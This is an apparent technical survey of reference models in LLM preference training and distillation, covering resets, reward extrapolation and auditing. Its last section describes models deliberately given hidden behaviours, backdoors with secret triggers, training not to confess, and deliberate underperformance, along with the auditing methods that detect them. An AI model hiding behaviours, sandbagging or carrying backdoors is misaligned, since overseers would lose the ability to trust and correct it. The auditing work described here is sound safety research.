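Developers often make a small model by distillation, training it on a larger model's outputs, and then run preference training with the distilled model as the reference. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that preference training should come first. Distillation tends to preserve common responses and drop rare ones. If it drops a desirable response, the small model seldom produces that response during preference training, and the KL penalty discourages any increase in its probability.

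The optimal policy's ratio to the reference, w = exp(r/β)/Z, depends on a response's reference probability only through Z, which a rare response barely affects. If distillation cuts a response's probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹, the optimal policy therefore also produces it about a million times less often. An extra reward of 13.8β, only 1.4 at β = 0.1, would make up the difference. The harder problem is that training will probably never sample the response, however high its reward.

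In ordinary DPO, the gradient for every preference pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Cha and Cho argue that the gradient vanishes when the reference gives the preferred response a tiny probability, but this is wrong at the start of training. The weight can still become very small before the policy makes the two responses equally likely, especially when β is large.

Cha and Cho's toy experiment uses points in a plane. The true distribution has eight clusters, a broad model has six, and a distilled model has three or four. The reward is highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. Even before alignment, the broad model produced more than twice as many points in the region of highest reward as the three-cluster model. Cha and Cho compared aligning the broad model and then distilling it with distilling first and then aligning the small model. Aligning first gave higher rewards and less variation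 between runs in nearly every setting, over 20 random seeds and with PPO, GRPO and DPO. More training did not fix the problem with distilling first. This makes sense because alignment makes the rare behaviour common, and distillation then preserves it.

The language-model experiments used the small SmolLM2 family. The broad model had 360 million parameters and was trained on samples from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The distilled model had 135 million parameters. Aligning first improved the reward and the match to the target with both PPO and DPO. It also improved coverage of the larger model's text with PPO, but slightly reduced it with DPO.

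The language experiment supports the argument less strongly than the toy one does. Its reward was the probability of a text under a third model, which Cha and Cho had deliberately concentrated on common text, so the experiment did not test whether a model could regain a rare desirable response. In both experiments, the model aligned first was also larger, and its capacity may explain part of the advantage. A cleaner test would train the small model twice, once with the broad model as its reference and once with the distilled model.

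### Several references at once

A developer who cannot choose between references could penalise the policy's divergence from each. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, solve this problem exactly. With weights α_i that sum to one, the penalty contains

Σ_i α_i log(π/π_i) = log π − log Π_i π_i^{α_i},

so the problem reduces to ordinary KL-penalised training with one reference, the normalised geometric mean of the originals. Its log-ratio is the weighted average of the separate log-ratios, plus a constant for each prompt.

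The geometric mean gives a response zero probability if any reference does, so it covers only the responses that all the references cover. With forward KL divergences, the combined reference is the weighted average of the probabilities, which covers every response that any reference covers. An earlier method, multi-reference preference optimization (MRPO), approximated the reverse KL problem in a way that leads to a harmonic mean. If a response has probability 0.1 under one model and 10⁻⁹ under another, with equal weights, then before normalization the weighted average is about 0.05, the geometric mean is 10⁻⁵, and the harmonic mean is about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

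| Combination | Probability before normalisation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.05 |
| Geometric mean | 0.00001 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.000000002 |

The ordinary average protects against missing support. With two equally weighted models, it at most doubles w compared with using the better of the two as the reference. But it also keeps half the probability that each model assigns to bad responses, whereas the geometric mean suppresses any response that either model makes very unlikely. However, the geometric mean is hard to sample from because its normalising constant sums over every possible response.

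In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) tested combinations of seven references with up to 14 billion parameters. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets and measured how often its length-normalised probabilities ranked new pairs correctly. For each pair, MRPO weights each reference by the absolute difference between its log-probabilities for the two responses. Wu and Echarghaoui object that this reuses the labelled pair the model is training on. But the absolute difference is the same whichever response people preferred, so it does not reveal the label. A better objection is that MRPO gives more weight to confident models even when they are wrong. On these data the most confident reference, Phi-3 Medium, was often wrong, and two of their own schemes that used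 confidence gave it most of the weight.

Wu and Echarghaoui's new weightings beat the old one, but on the safety dataset, ordinary DPO with a single reference beat every multi-reference method for six of the seven references. On UltraFeedback, only one combination beat the single references, by a margin within the error bars, and the original weighting failed numerically within five batches. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference mainly keeps text coherent and that its particular strengths matter little. This is hard to reconcile with the large differences that Liu and colleagues found between references. The experiments were small, the references had similar abilities, and ranking accuracy does not measure the quality of generated answers, but the results do show that adding references does not reliably improve performance.

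### Resetting the reference

The reference can also move during training. A developer can train for a while, make the current policy the new reference, and continue. In theory this adds nothing that a smaller β would not. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after k rounds is

π_k ∝ π₀ exp(k r/β),

which is the optimum of a single run with β/k. In the three-response example, two rounds at β = 1 lead to the same probabilities as one run at β = 0.5. The log-ratio between the last policy and the first is the sum of the log-ratios of the separate rounds, as in telescoping.

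In practice, training rarely reaches the optimum, so the result also depends on the path training takes. Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), a 2025 recipe for long training runs, resets the reference to the current policy when the reward stops improving. Its developers reported that the penalty against a fixed reference had come to dominate the objective and slow the updates. At the optimum, r − β log w is equal for all responses, so the policy cannot improve the objective further. A reset returns every log-ratio to zero, so the penalty no longer offsets differences in reward.

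Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts. A large reward model supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the true reward was known. The table gives win rates against reference summaries.

| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets | DPO, fixed reference | DPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
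| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

With reinforcement learning, resets brought large gains on three of the four models. Lowering β with a fixed reference did not match these gains on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, so the β/k formula does not fully explain them. Ackermann and colleagues observed that the gradient grew after each reset and then shrank, and that the policy moved to flatter regions of the reward, where the reward model was more accurate. They suggest that DPO gained little because it has no separate reward model to exploit.

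Resets also require many more training steps, and their advantage did not carry over to general instructions. On those, the win rates with resets and with a fixed reference were 17.4% and 16.9% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 27.1% and 27.6% for the one with 1.5 billion, and 49.2% and 52.8% for the one with 3 billion.

A moving average applies the same idea gradually. After every step, the reference's parameters move a small fraction of the way towards the policy's. If the fraction is 1%, the reference lags by roughly 100 steps. In Zhang and Ba's search experiments, described in the previous section, replacing a fixed reference with a moving average added 3.6 points with the same k3 loss.

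### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, offer a different explanation for why resets help. They measure a model's coverage by the average number of attempts it needs to produce a best possible response. Training can greatly increase this number even as the average reward rises, a failure they call coverage collapse.

Suppose, for example, that a policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and their rewards are 1, 0.95 and 0, so the average reward is 0.865. If each response has its own logit, exact gradient ascent changes that logit in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.2 × 0.135 = 0.027 for the best response and 0.7 × 0.085 = 0.060 for the second-best. The second-best response's logit rises faster because the policy already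 produces that response more often, and after normalisation the best response becomes less likely.

Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model produces the best response at least one time in six, and prove that training to within ε of the maximum reward must first make that response's probability exponentially small in 1/√ε. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. Sampling noise is not the cause, because the gradients are exact. A KL penalty to the base model does not prevent the collapse, because any penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is too weak to stop it.

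With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round, because later rounds continue the improvement. Let C be the base model's average number of attempts. If each of k rounds comes close enough to its own optimum, the final policy's reward falls short of the maximum by at most

β log(2C)/k,

and on most prompts every intermediate policy produces the best responses at least half as often as the base model did. With C = 6, β = 1 and k = 100, the shortfall is at most 0.025.

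"Close enough" is demanding here, since each round must end within about 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats of its optimum. The guarantee about intermediate policies then covers at least 79% of prompts. The full guarantees, which also bound the number of training steps, mostly assume that the policy only reweights a fixed set of features and that the reward is linear in the same features. Under these assumptions, one version of PPO with resets needs a number of steps that grows as 1/ε³. Ignoring constants, the exponential training requirement of a fixed reference exceeds this only when ε is below about 0.003. The theory identifies a real way for training to fail, but it does not show how often large models fail this way.

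The analysis also covers methods that fit log-ratios directly, including those behind the Kimi family of language models. These methods train π so that β log(π/π_t) equals the reward minus a baseline, where π_t is the latest reference. The correct baseline, β log Z, is hard to compute, so one version uses the average reward instead. In the three-response example, the average reward is 0.11, while β log Z is 0.198 at β = 1 and 0.116 at β = 10. The approximation is therefore accurate when the penalty is strong, and frequent resets make such a strong penalty practical.

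### The case for a fixed anchor

Huang and colleagues treat the training reward as the true goal, and they guarantee that resets let the policy maximise it. A developer with a flawed reward model wants to avoid that outcome. A penalty against the latest policy limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves overall.

In the earlier example, a response has a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and a reward that is too high by 2.3. With a fixed reference and β = 1, the optimal policy makes it about ten times as likely, which is harmless. With resets, each round multiplies its probability by about ten, so after ten rounds the policy generates it 1% of the time. The KL divergence from the latest reference stays below 0.02 nats in every round. In practice, sampling would probably miss the response in the early rounds, but errors on more common responses would compound in the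 same way.

It therefore makes most sense to keep the reference fixed when the reward is learned and to reset it when a reliable program checks the answers. Ackermann and colleagues' summarization results are a partial exception, since resets improved the true reward even though training used a learned one. A developer can also combine the two approaches by resetting the reference used in the penalty, tracking divergence from the original model, and stopping training when that divergence reaches a set limit.

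| Reference | What it protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | A limit on total drift; equal initial weights in DPO | Keeps the checkpoint's gaps and wrong rankings |
| Base model | Rare responses that fine-tuning removed | Far from the target; the log-ratio includes changes in format and style |
| Larger model, aligned before distillation | Rare desirable responses | Costlier training; the final distillation can still lose coverage |
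| Stronger outside model | Good rankings that the policy can catch up with | Poor results if the models are too different |
| Previously trained copy (Pre-DPO) | More weight on pairs the model can learn | Repeats the first run's mistakes; doubles the training |
| Geometric mean of several models | Excludes what any one model finds very unlikely | Loses responses that one model lacks |
| Average of several models | Everything that any of the models covers | Keeps each model's bad habits |
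| None (SimPO) | Memory and computation | Favours common text; no anchor against forgetting |
| Resets or a moving average | Continued progress, with ratios near 1 | No limit on total drift; reward errors compound |

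## What happens when the learned log-ratio is scaled up?

Training for k rounds with resets has the same optimum as one run with β divided by k. A developer with the models from before and after fine-tuning can aim for such an optimum directly by multiplying their log-ratio by a factor λ greater than 1. This step, called reward extrapolation, can produce a student that outperforms its teacher, but it also amplifies everything in the log-ratio that is unrelated to quality.

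### The extrapolated target

Call the fine-tuned model the teacher, π_T, and let w = π_T/π_ref. The extrapolated target is

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · w(y|x)^λ / Z_λ(x), with Z_λ(x) = E_{y~π_ref}[ w(y|x)^λ ].

The scaled distribution is the reference model at λ = 0 and, because w averages to one over the reference's responses, the teacher at λ = 1.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that raising λ is the same as lowering β. If the teacher is the optimum for a reward r, then w^λ is proportional to exp(λr/β), so the target is the optimum for the same reward with a penalty of β/λ. Setting λ to 1.25 cuts the penalty by a fifth. In the three-response example from the first section, λ = 2 gives the same probabilities as halving β did.

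The normaliser Z_λ depends on the tail of the ratio w. At λ = 2 it is the average of w² over the reference's responses, which equals 1 + χ²(π_T‖π_ref). At larger λ it is a higher moment of w, which a few responses with very large ratios can dominate.

Suppose one response has a reference probability of 10⁻⁶ and a teacher probability of 10⁻⁴, while nearly all other responses have a ratio of about 1. That response's unnormalised weight is 10⁻⁶ · 100^λ. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a teacher that gives the response a probability of 10⁻⁵.

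| λ | Unnormalised weight | Share of the target | Share if the teacher's probability were 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1.25 | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% |

At λ = 3, a response that the teacher writes once in 10,000 attempts has a probability of one half. This happens even though the teacher is close to the reference by the usual measures, with a KL divergence from it of 0.0004 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 0.01.

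Errors grow in the same way. If the correct probability is 10⁻⁵ but the teacher assigns 10⁻⁴, the log-ratio is too high by 2.3 nats, and extrapolation multiplies that error by λ. The response becomes about 100 times too likely at λ = 2 and about 500 times too likely at λ = 3.

### What does extrapolation improve?

Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove in *DREOPD* that if the teacher is the exact optimum for a reward r, the target's average reward rises with λ at a rate of Var(r)/β, where the variance is over the target's responses. The average reward therefore keeps rising until all the responses the target still produces have equal rewards.

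Every teacher is optimal for its own implicit reward, so scaling up the log-ratio always raises that reward. This guarantee does not mean people would prefer the result. That depends on how well the log-ratio tracks quality on the responses that gain probability.

The undertrained policy from the first section gave the three responses probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, so w is 2 for both B and C, although C's true reward is twice B's. Setting λ = 2 raises the average reward from 0.22 to 0.40, because the policy had moved in a useful direction and stopped early. But since w is the same for B and C, no value of λ can change their probabilities relative to each other. As λ grows, the target approaches 90% B and 10% C, with an average reward of 1.1, while always writing C would earn 2.

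### Extrapolating one token at a time

Nobody can compute Z_λ for whole responses, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula separately to each token. The next-token probabilities are then

softmax( λ h_T + (1 − λ) h_ref ),

where h_T and h_ref are the two models' logits. This requires running both models, which doubles the time and memory needed to generate text.

The per-token version only approximates the exact target. Suppose both models start a response with token a or token b equally often. Their distributions are identical after a, but after b the reference splits evenly between two continuations and the teacher always produces the same one. At λ = 2, the exact target starts with b two-thirds of the time, because w² averages 2 after b and 1 after a under the reference. The per-token version starts with b half the time, since it doesn't account for the ratios of later tokens when weighting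 the first.

Liu and colleagues tried λ up to 10 with Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the reference model gave instructions and the aligned model refused. At λ = 10, the combination still refused, but its words ran together and it began to lose coherence. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies the same formula to image models, reports that mixtures with λ between 0 and 1 are the most stable.

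A developer can also extrapolate the network's parameters by moving them past the teacher along the line from the reference to the teacher. Extrapolating the logits is a first-order approximation to extrapolating the parameters (*RISE*, 2026).

### Generalized on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the responses, and each token's score is log π_T − log π_θ, where π_T is the teacher and π_θ is the student. A token scores above zero if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. Training on these scores lowers KL(π_θ‖π_T) on text that the student generates.

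Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, start from the rewriting used earlier for DIL. With any reference model, it turns on-policy distillation into KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the teacher's log-ratio, log(π_T/π_ref), as the reward and β equal to 1. Generalized on-policy distillation (G-OPD) multiplies the reward by λ and leaves the penalty alone. Its optimum is the extrapolated target. Yang and colleagues call the version with λ above 1 ExOPD. A token's score becomes

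[ log π_T − log π_θ ] + (λ − 1)[ log π_T − log π_ref ].

The first bracket pulls the student toward the teacher, and the second pushes it beyond the teacher. Each token gets credit only for its own score, so the training target is the per-token version. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) shows that the normaliser never has to be computed, because log Z is the same for every token at a given prefix and its effect on the gradient averages to zero.

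Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into two teachers, one for mathematics and one for code. The original model was both the student and the reference. They tried seven values of λ from 0 to 1.5. Between 0 and 1, accuracy and response length rose steadily from the student's level to the teacher's. The best value was 1.25. At 1.5, training could become unstable and results got worse.

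The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions and three coding benchmarks. In the last two columns, one student learned from both teachers. The ExPO method extrapolates parameters.

| Method | Mathematics, one teacher | Code, one teacher | Mathematics, both teachers | Code, both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 | 46.0 | 61.2 |
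| Supervised training on teachers' text | – | – | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ExPO | 45.8 | 61.0 | 45.0 | 62.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 | 47.7 | 62.0 |

ExOPD's student beat both teachers, but only by one or two points. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher to 46.9, which is less than ExOPD's student reached in 50 steps. When Yang and colleagues used teachers trained for 1,200 steps, the student's lead over the mathematics teacher shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3, while its lead over the code teacher was 1.2. The mathematics result fits the example of the undertrained teacher, in which extrapolation supplies progress that the teacher had not yet made.

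The theory explains these results only loosely, because Yang and colleagues trained both teachers with a KL coefficient of zero. There was therefore no β for λ to lower, and no guarantee that the teachers' log-ratios are proportional to their training rewards.

ExOPD also makes answers longer. Yang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the length bias of summed log-ratios. But their score for each token leaves out later tokens, so the student isn't directly rewarded for writing more. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning had already lengthened the teachers' answers, and extrapolation extends that change along with the others.

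### Why the teacher's own starting model is the better reference

When a small student learns from a large teacher, the student and the teacher have different starting models. At λ = 1 the choice of reference makes no difference, because it cancels. At any other value it determines the direction of the extra push. If the reference is the student's starting model, the log-ratio splits into two parts:

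log(π_T/π_student) = log(π_T/π_T,start) + log(π_T,start/π_student).

The first part is what post-training changed in the teacher. The second is the difference between two models of different sizes, including their usual wording and format. Suppose the teacher's starting model produced a token 20 times as often as the student, and reinforcement learning then doubled the token's probability in the teacher. At λ = 1.25, scaling adds 0.92 nats to the teacher's log-probability for that token if the reference is the student's model, and 0.17 nats if it is the teacher's starting model.

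With the student's model as the reference, ExOPD still helped smaller students learn from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. On mathematics, a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 25.4, compared with 23.1 for ordinary on-policy distillation, and a 4-billion-parameter student scored 45.3, compared with 42.6. The teacher scored 59.7. Yang and colleagues had no access to that teacher's starting model, so they used their own 4-billion-parameter teachers to test the teacher's starting model as the reference. This improved results on both mathematics and code but required running a larger reference model. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) uses the same reference in its ExOPD experiments.

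Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, measured how much of the gap between teacher and student concerns style. On mathematics problems, the average absolute log-ratio was 1.23 nats on tokens for wording and formatting and 0.35 on mathematical ones. Comparing the student with its own pretrained base instead did not remove this imbalance. The difference on style tokens was then 4.1 times the difference on mathematical tokens, compared with 3.5 times between teacher and student. But that comparison covers all of post-training, and a checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning might give a difference less dominated by style.

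They also ran ExOPD on five pairs of models. With Qwen3 teachers and students, it beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 1.3 to 4.3 points. With a teacher from another family, MiMo-7B, it scored 44.4, while ordinary distillation scored 50.7. We would expect this if much of the log-ratio between unrelated models were noise for teaching mathematics, but one pair isn't enough to establish the cause.

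The paper's own method scales up the student's change instead of the teacher's. Each token's score is the student's current log-ratio to its own base, measured relative to the average at that position, and the method drops the token if the teacher's signal has the opposite sign. An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way scored 76.1, above its teacher's 73.8. Without the teacher's check, the score rewards any departure from the base, and a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained that way scored zero on all six benchmarks, with all its answers 5 to 13 tokens long.

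### REOPD: adapting the scale to reliability

A fixed λ multiplies every token's log-ratio equally. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, give each token its own factor,

λ_t = 1 + γ q_t,

and leave the pull toward the teacher unchanged. The weight q_t measures how closely the student and teacher agree on the sampled token. It is exp(−k3/τ), where k3 is the divergence estimator from an earlier section, applied to the student and the teacher, and τ is 0.007. With so small a τ, the weight falls quickly. If the teacher finds a token 10% more likely than the student does, q_t is 0.51, and at 30% it is 0.005. REOPD therefore extrapolates almost only where the student has already caught up with the teacher.

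The factor γ is a batch-wide budget between 0 and 1. It increases with the share of the total log-ratio that remains after weighting and decreases when the remaining log-ratios are large.

| Setting | On-policy distillation | ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | ExOPD, best fixed λ | REOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one teacher | 46.28 | 47.47 | 47.47 | 47.66 |
| Code, one teacher | 62.55 | 61.72 | 63.60 | 63.45 |
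| Mathematics, both teachers | 46.43 | 46.98 | 46.98 | 47.01 |
| Code, both teachers | 61.99 | 62.90 | 62.90 | 63.32 |

The best fixed value was 1.25 for mathematics and 1.5 for code with one teacher. At 1.25, ExOPD scored lower on code than ordinary distillation. REOPD scores within half a point of the best fixed value in each setting, without a search. The mathematics scores come from 3,840 sampled answers, so sampling alone gives each score a standard error of up to 0.8 points.

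The token weight matters more than the adaptive budget. Removing the weight lowered the mathematics score to 43.39, while replacing the adaptive budget with a fixed 0.25 left the score at 47.66. By the end of training, the budget was at or near its maximum of 1 in every run, so it had effectively stopped adapting. Without the token weight, a budget of 1 means λ = 2 for every token, which probably explains the drop to 43.39.

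Sun and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not imply correctness. If the student has copied a mistake from its teacher, q_t is close to 1 and the mistake gets the full extra push.

### D²-OPD: separating direction from distance

A fixed λ can barely move the target away from the teacher at one position and move it far at the next, because the shift depends on the size of the log-ratio at each position. Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D²-OPD*, prove that a score with a tiny average error can still put a large share of the target's probability on tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher. For example, if λ = 2 and a token has a one-in-a-million probability under the teacher, an error of 13.8 nats on that token gives it half the target's probability, even though the root-mean-square error over the teacher's distribution is only 0.014 nats.

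Their remedy is to choose the direction first and limit the distance separately. At each position, they consider only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens and set the target to

q(a) ∝ π_T(a) exp( b · d(a) ),

where d is the direction and b plays the part of λ − 1. They let b go as high as 19, but lower it wherever the target's KL divergence from the teacher would exceed a bound ε, usually 1 nat. Under this bound, tokens to which the teacher gives a total probability ρ can receive at most (ε + log 2)/log(1/ρ) of the target. For ρ = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 1, that is 18%.

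The direction d combines the teacher's log-ratios to two references, its own starting model and the initial student. Each log-ratio's weight is inversely proportional to its variance at each position, so the reference closer to the teacher gets more weight. If the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1.5 nats, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

The student then learns from the target by forward KL. Reverse KL gives almost no gradient on tokens the student rarely produces, and extrapolation may favour those tokens.

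The table gives average scores on three mathematics competitions. In the last column, the teacher's starting model was not available, so the initial student was the only reference. Direct-OPD, the method of Feng and colleagues from the first section, adds the teacher's log-ratio to the student's starting probabilities.

| Method | 8B teacher, 4B student | 4B teacher, 1.7B student | 30B teacher, 8B student |
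|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 19.6 | 4.8 | 27.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 27.6 | 14.2 | 38.9 |
| ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | 32.1 | 20.0 | 33.8 |
| Direct-OPD | 34.1 | 18.3 | 44.5 |
| D²-OPD | 47.2 | 22.3 | 46.3 |
| Teacher | 77.8 | 34.7 | 78.4 |

D²-OPD scores highest in all three settings, and its answers were also among the shortest. ExOPD did worse than plain distillation in the third setting, and λ = 2 did worse in the first, scoring 23.3. No student came near its teacher, so extrapolation mostly helped these students move faster toward the teacher's level. Fang, Wang and Pei trained each configuration once. ExOPD at λ = 1 should be the same method as on-policy distillation, but it scored 26.1 and on-policy distillation scored 27.6, so differences of a point or two mean little.

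They also removed the parts of the method one at a time in the first setting.

| Version of D²-OPD | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 47.2 |
| Without the bound on distance | 43.3 |
| Without the bound or the cap of 19 on b | 42.7 |
| Initial student as the only reference | 45.1 |
| Teacher's starting model as the only reference | 44.3 |
| Reverse KL | 44.4 |
| No extrapolation | 34.2 |

Extrapolation adds 13 points and the bound adds about 4. Even with practically no limit on b, the method scored far higher than ExOPD, so confining the target to the teacher's top 16 tokens may provide much of the protection. With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, loosening ε from 1 to 16 nats raised the score from 43.2 to 48.5, so a tight bound can also limit a student's improvement.

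Using the teacher's starting model as the reference did no better here than using the initial student, contrary to what Yang and colleagues argue. The difference is less than a point and comes from single runs, but it suggests that the teacher's starting model is not always the better reference.

The bound applies to each position separately. During the second half of training, it was typically active at 34% of positions. Over a 500-token response, 1 nat at each such position adds up to about 170 nats. D²-OPD therefore limits extreme choices of single tokens but not the target's total divergence from the teacher.

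### Deliberately degraded references

Researchers who work on image models have tried making the reference worse on purpose. Lin, Cai and colleagues study flow-matching models, which turn noise into an image in small steps and predict a velocity, the direction of change, at each one. The extrapolated velocity is

v_T + (λ − 1)(v_T − v_ref).

If the reference is close to the teacher, the difference between their velocities is small and has little effect. Rounding the reference's velocities to 8 bits widens the difference. With three teachers and λ = 1.25, this raised the student's average over seven measures from 0.984 to 0.994, with each measure rescaled to between 0 and 1. Coarser 4-bit rounding gave much smaller gains or none.

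Their theory supports this only in part. They model a degraded reference as one that training has moved away from the reward, by an amount written as a negative ρ. The target then has an effective strength of 1 + (λ − 1)(1 − ρ). With λ = 1.25 and ρ = −1, the strength is 1.5, which an ordinary reference would give at λ = 1.5. In this model, degrading the reference has the same effect as increasing λ. Any further benefit must come from a change in the direction of the push, which the theory does not cover.

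*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) recommends a weaker model that makes the same kinds of mistakes as the better one, only larger, so that moving away from it also reduces the better model's mistakes. If the weaker model were damaged in an unrelated way, moving away from it would exaggerate the absence of that damage. Language model developers have usually aimed for a reference that differs from the teacher only by the training they want to amplify, rather than a degraded one.

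Guidance in image models carries the same risk of overshooting. It extrapolates from a model's predictions with and without a prompt. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove that if those predictions contain any error, strong enough guidance produces samples outside the support of the real data.

### Rare responses

In the example at the start of this section, a response that the reference writes once in a million attempts has half the target's probability at λ = 3. A student that starts from the reference would probably never find that response, so it can look fine after training even when the target is terrible. Yang and colleagues trained on 1,024 responses per step for 50 steps, which gives such a response a 5% chance of appearing at all.

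Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, tested how far this protection extends. They trained teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs, a mistake the students almost never made. After 42 steps of ordinary on-policy distillation, which uses reverse KL, the students' error rate had risen by less than 0.05 points. With forward KL, it rose by 13 to 23 points. Under reverse KL, the expected push on a token is proportional to the student's own probability of choosing it, so the student is slow to learn a mistake it rarely makes, even though the objective favours it.

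The protection only delays the mistake. When Li and colleagues trained for 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 students ended up making the mistake as often as the teacher. Students that made it in as few as 0.11% of their outputs before training reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps.

Extrapolation trains the student toward a higher mistake rate. The target's log-odds of making the mistake are λ times the teacher's minus (λ − 1) times the reference's. If the teacher makes the mistake 22% of the time and the student starts at 0.1%, the target at λ = 1.4 makes it 73% of the time. Most students in the experiment still avoided the mistake at this setting. For the smallest student, with 0.8 billion parameters, the mistake rate rose by an average of 23.6 points, with an uncertainty interval from 0 to 70. Presumably some runs never adopted the mistake and others made it far more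 often than the teacher did.

The same mechanism should apply to rare good responses. Raising λ makes them a large part of the target without making the student much more likely to sample them during training. Forward KL, as used in D²-OPD, removes both this obstacle and the accidental protection against rare mistakes at positions the student reaches.

It is still unknown whether large log-ratios on rare responses are usually right. Apart from the work on injected errors, these experiments report average accuracy on mathematics, code or images, and a response that appears 1% of the time barely affects that average. Li and colleagues also found that choosing the most likely token at every step, a common way to evaluate models, missed the inherited mistake in their Qwen3 students. They recommend checking randomly sampled outputs as well. It takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing,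 at least once, a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time.

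## What does the log-ratio reveal about what fine-tuning changed?

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to quality. These changes make extrapolation risky for a developer, but they are useful to an auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning did. The auditor doesn't need the log-ratio to be a reward, so β and whether training reached the optimum don't matter. The log-ratio gives the exact change in log-probability for any given text, but it is hard to find the texts where the change is large without knowing what to look for.

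### What dividing by the reference removes

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on documents that contain false claims about baking. Three texts might then have these log-probabilities, in nats.

| Text | Fine-tuned model | Reference | log w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stock polite phrase | −8 | −8.2 | 0.2 |
| A false claim about baking | −30 | −75 | 45 |
| Random letters | −190 | −190.5 | 0.5 |

Ranking the texts by their probability under the fine-tuned model puts the polite phrase first, and ranking them by how unlikely they are under the reference model puts the random letters first. Only the ratio puts the baking claim first, because dividing the two probabilities cancels whatever makes a text likely or unlikely under both models.

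The same cancellation hides any flaw the reference already had. The log-ratio also measures relative change, so it can be large for changes users would not notice. Raising a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million adds 6.9 nats, while raising it from 40% to 80%, which users would notice, adds only 0.69.

### Ranking generated text

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a standard test for auditing methods. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and submits ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary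 chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best of 12 additional tools has a helper model write varied openings for the audited model to continue, and it raised this rate to 58.0%.

Perplexity differencing does better by comparing the model with a reference. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so likely text has low perplexity. The method gives the fine-tuned model about 10,000 three-token openings from web pages, code and other general text. The model completes each opening with up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely one. The method then ranks the completions by how much higher their perplexity is under the reference. For a text of T tokens,

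perplexity under the reference / perplexity under the policy = w^(1/T).

Always choosing the most likely token keeps the policy's perplexity low, so the ranking approximates a ranking by log-ratio per token. Given the top-ranked completions, the AuditBench agent identified the hidden behaviour 73% of the time, with a near-perfect score on the models trained on documents.

A wider test covered 76 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and for the vast majority, the top completions revealed what the model had learned in fine-tuning. Some of these models had a backdoor, a behaviour that should appear only after a secret trigger. When that behaviour was to produce an exact sentence, the sentence typically ranked first even though the openings did not include the trigger.

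The method can rank only what the model writes. It failed on models trained to deliberately underperform on tests, and in one case it found only a habit of double negatives that the developers had planted as a distraction. It also found no clear sign that another model had learned to assume its user was female.

### Tokens the model never writes

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) examines the whole vocabulary instead of generated text. It runs both models on ordinary web pages and subtracts the reference's logit for each token from the fine-tuned model's. This difference equals the token's log-ratio plus a constant shared by every token at that position, so both give the same ranking. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, the method records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and it counts how often each token appears in these lists. A token whose probability rises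 from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ will almost never appear in generated text, but its log-ratio is 4.6 nats, so it can make the list at many positions.

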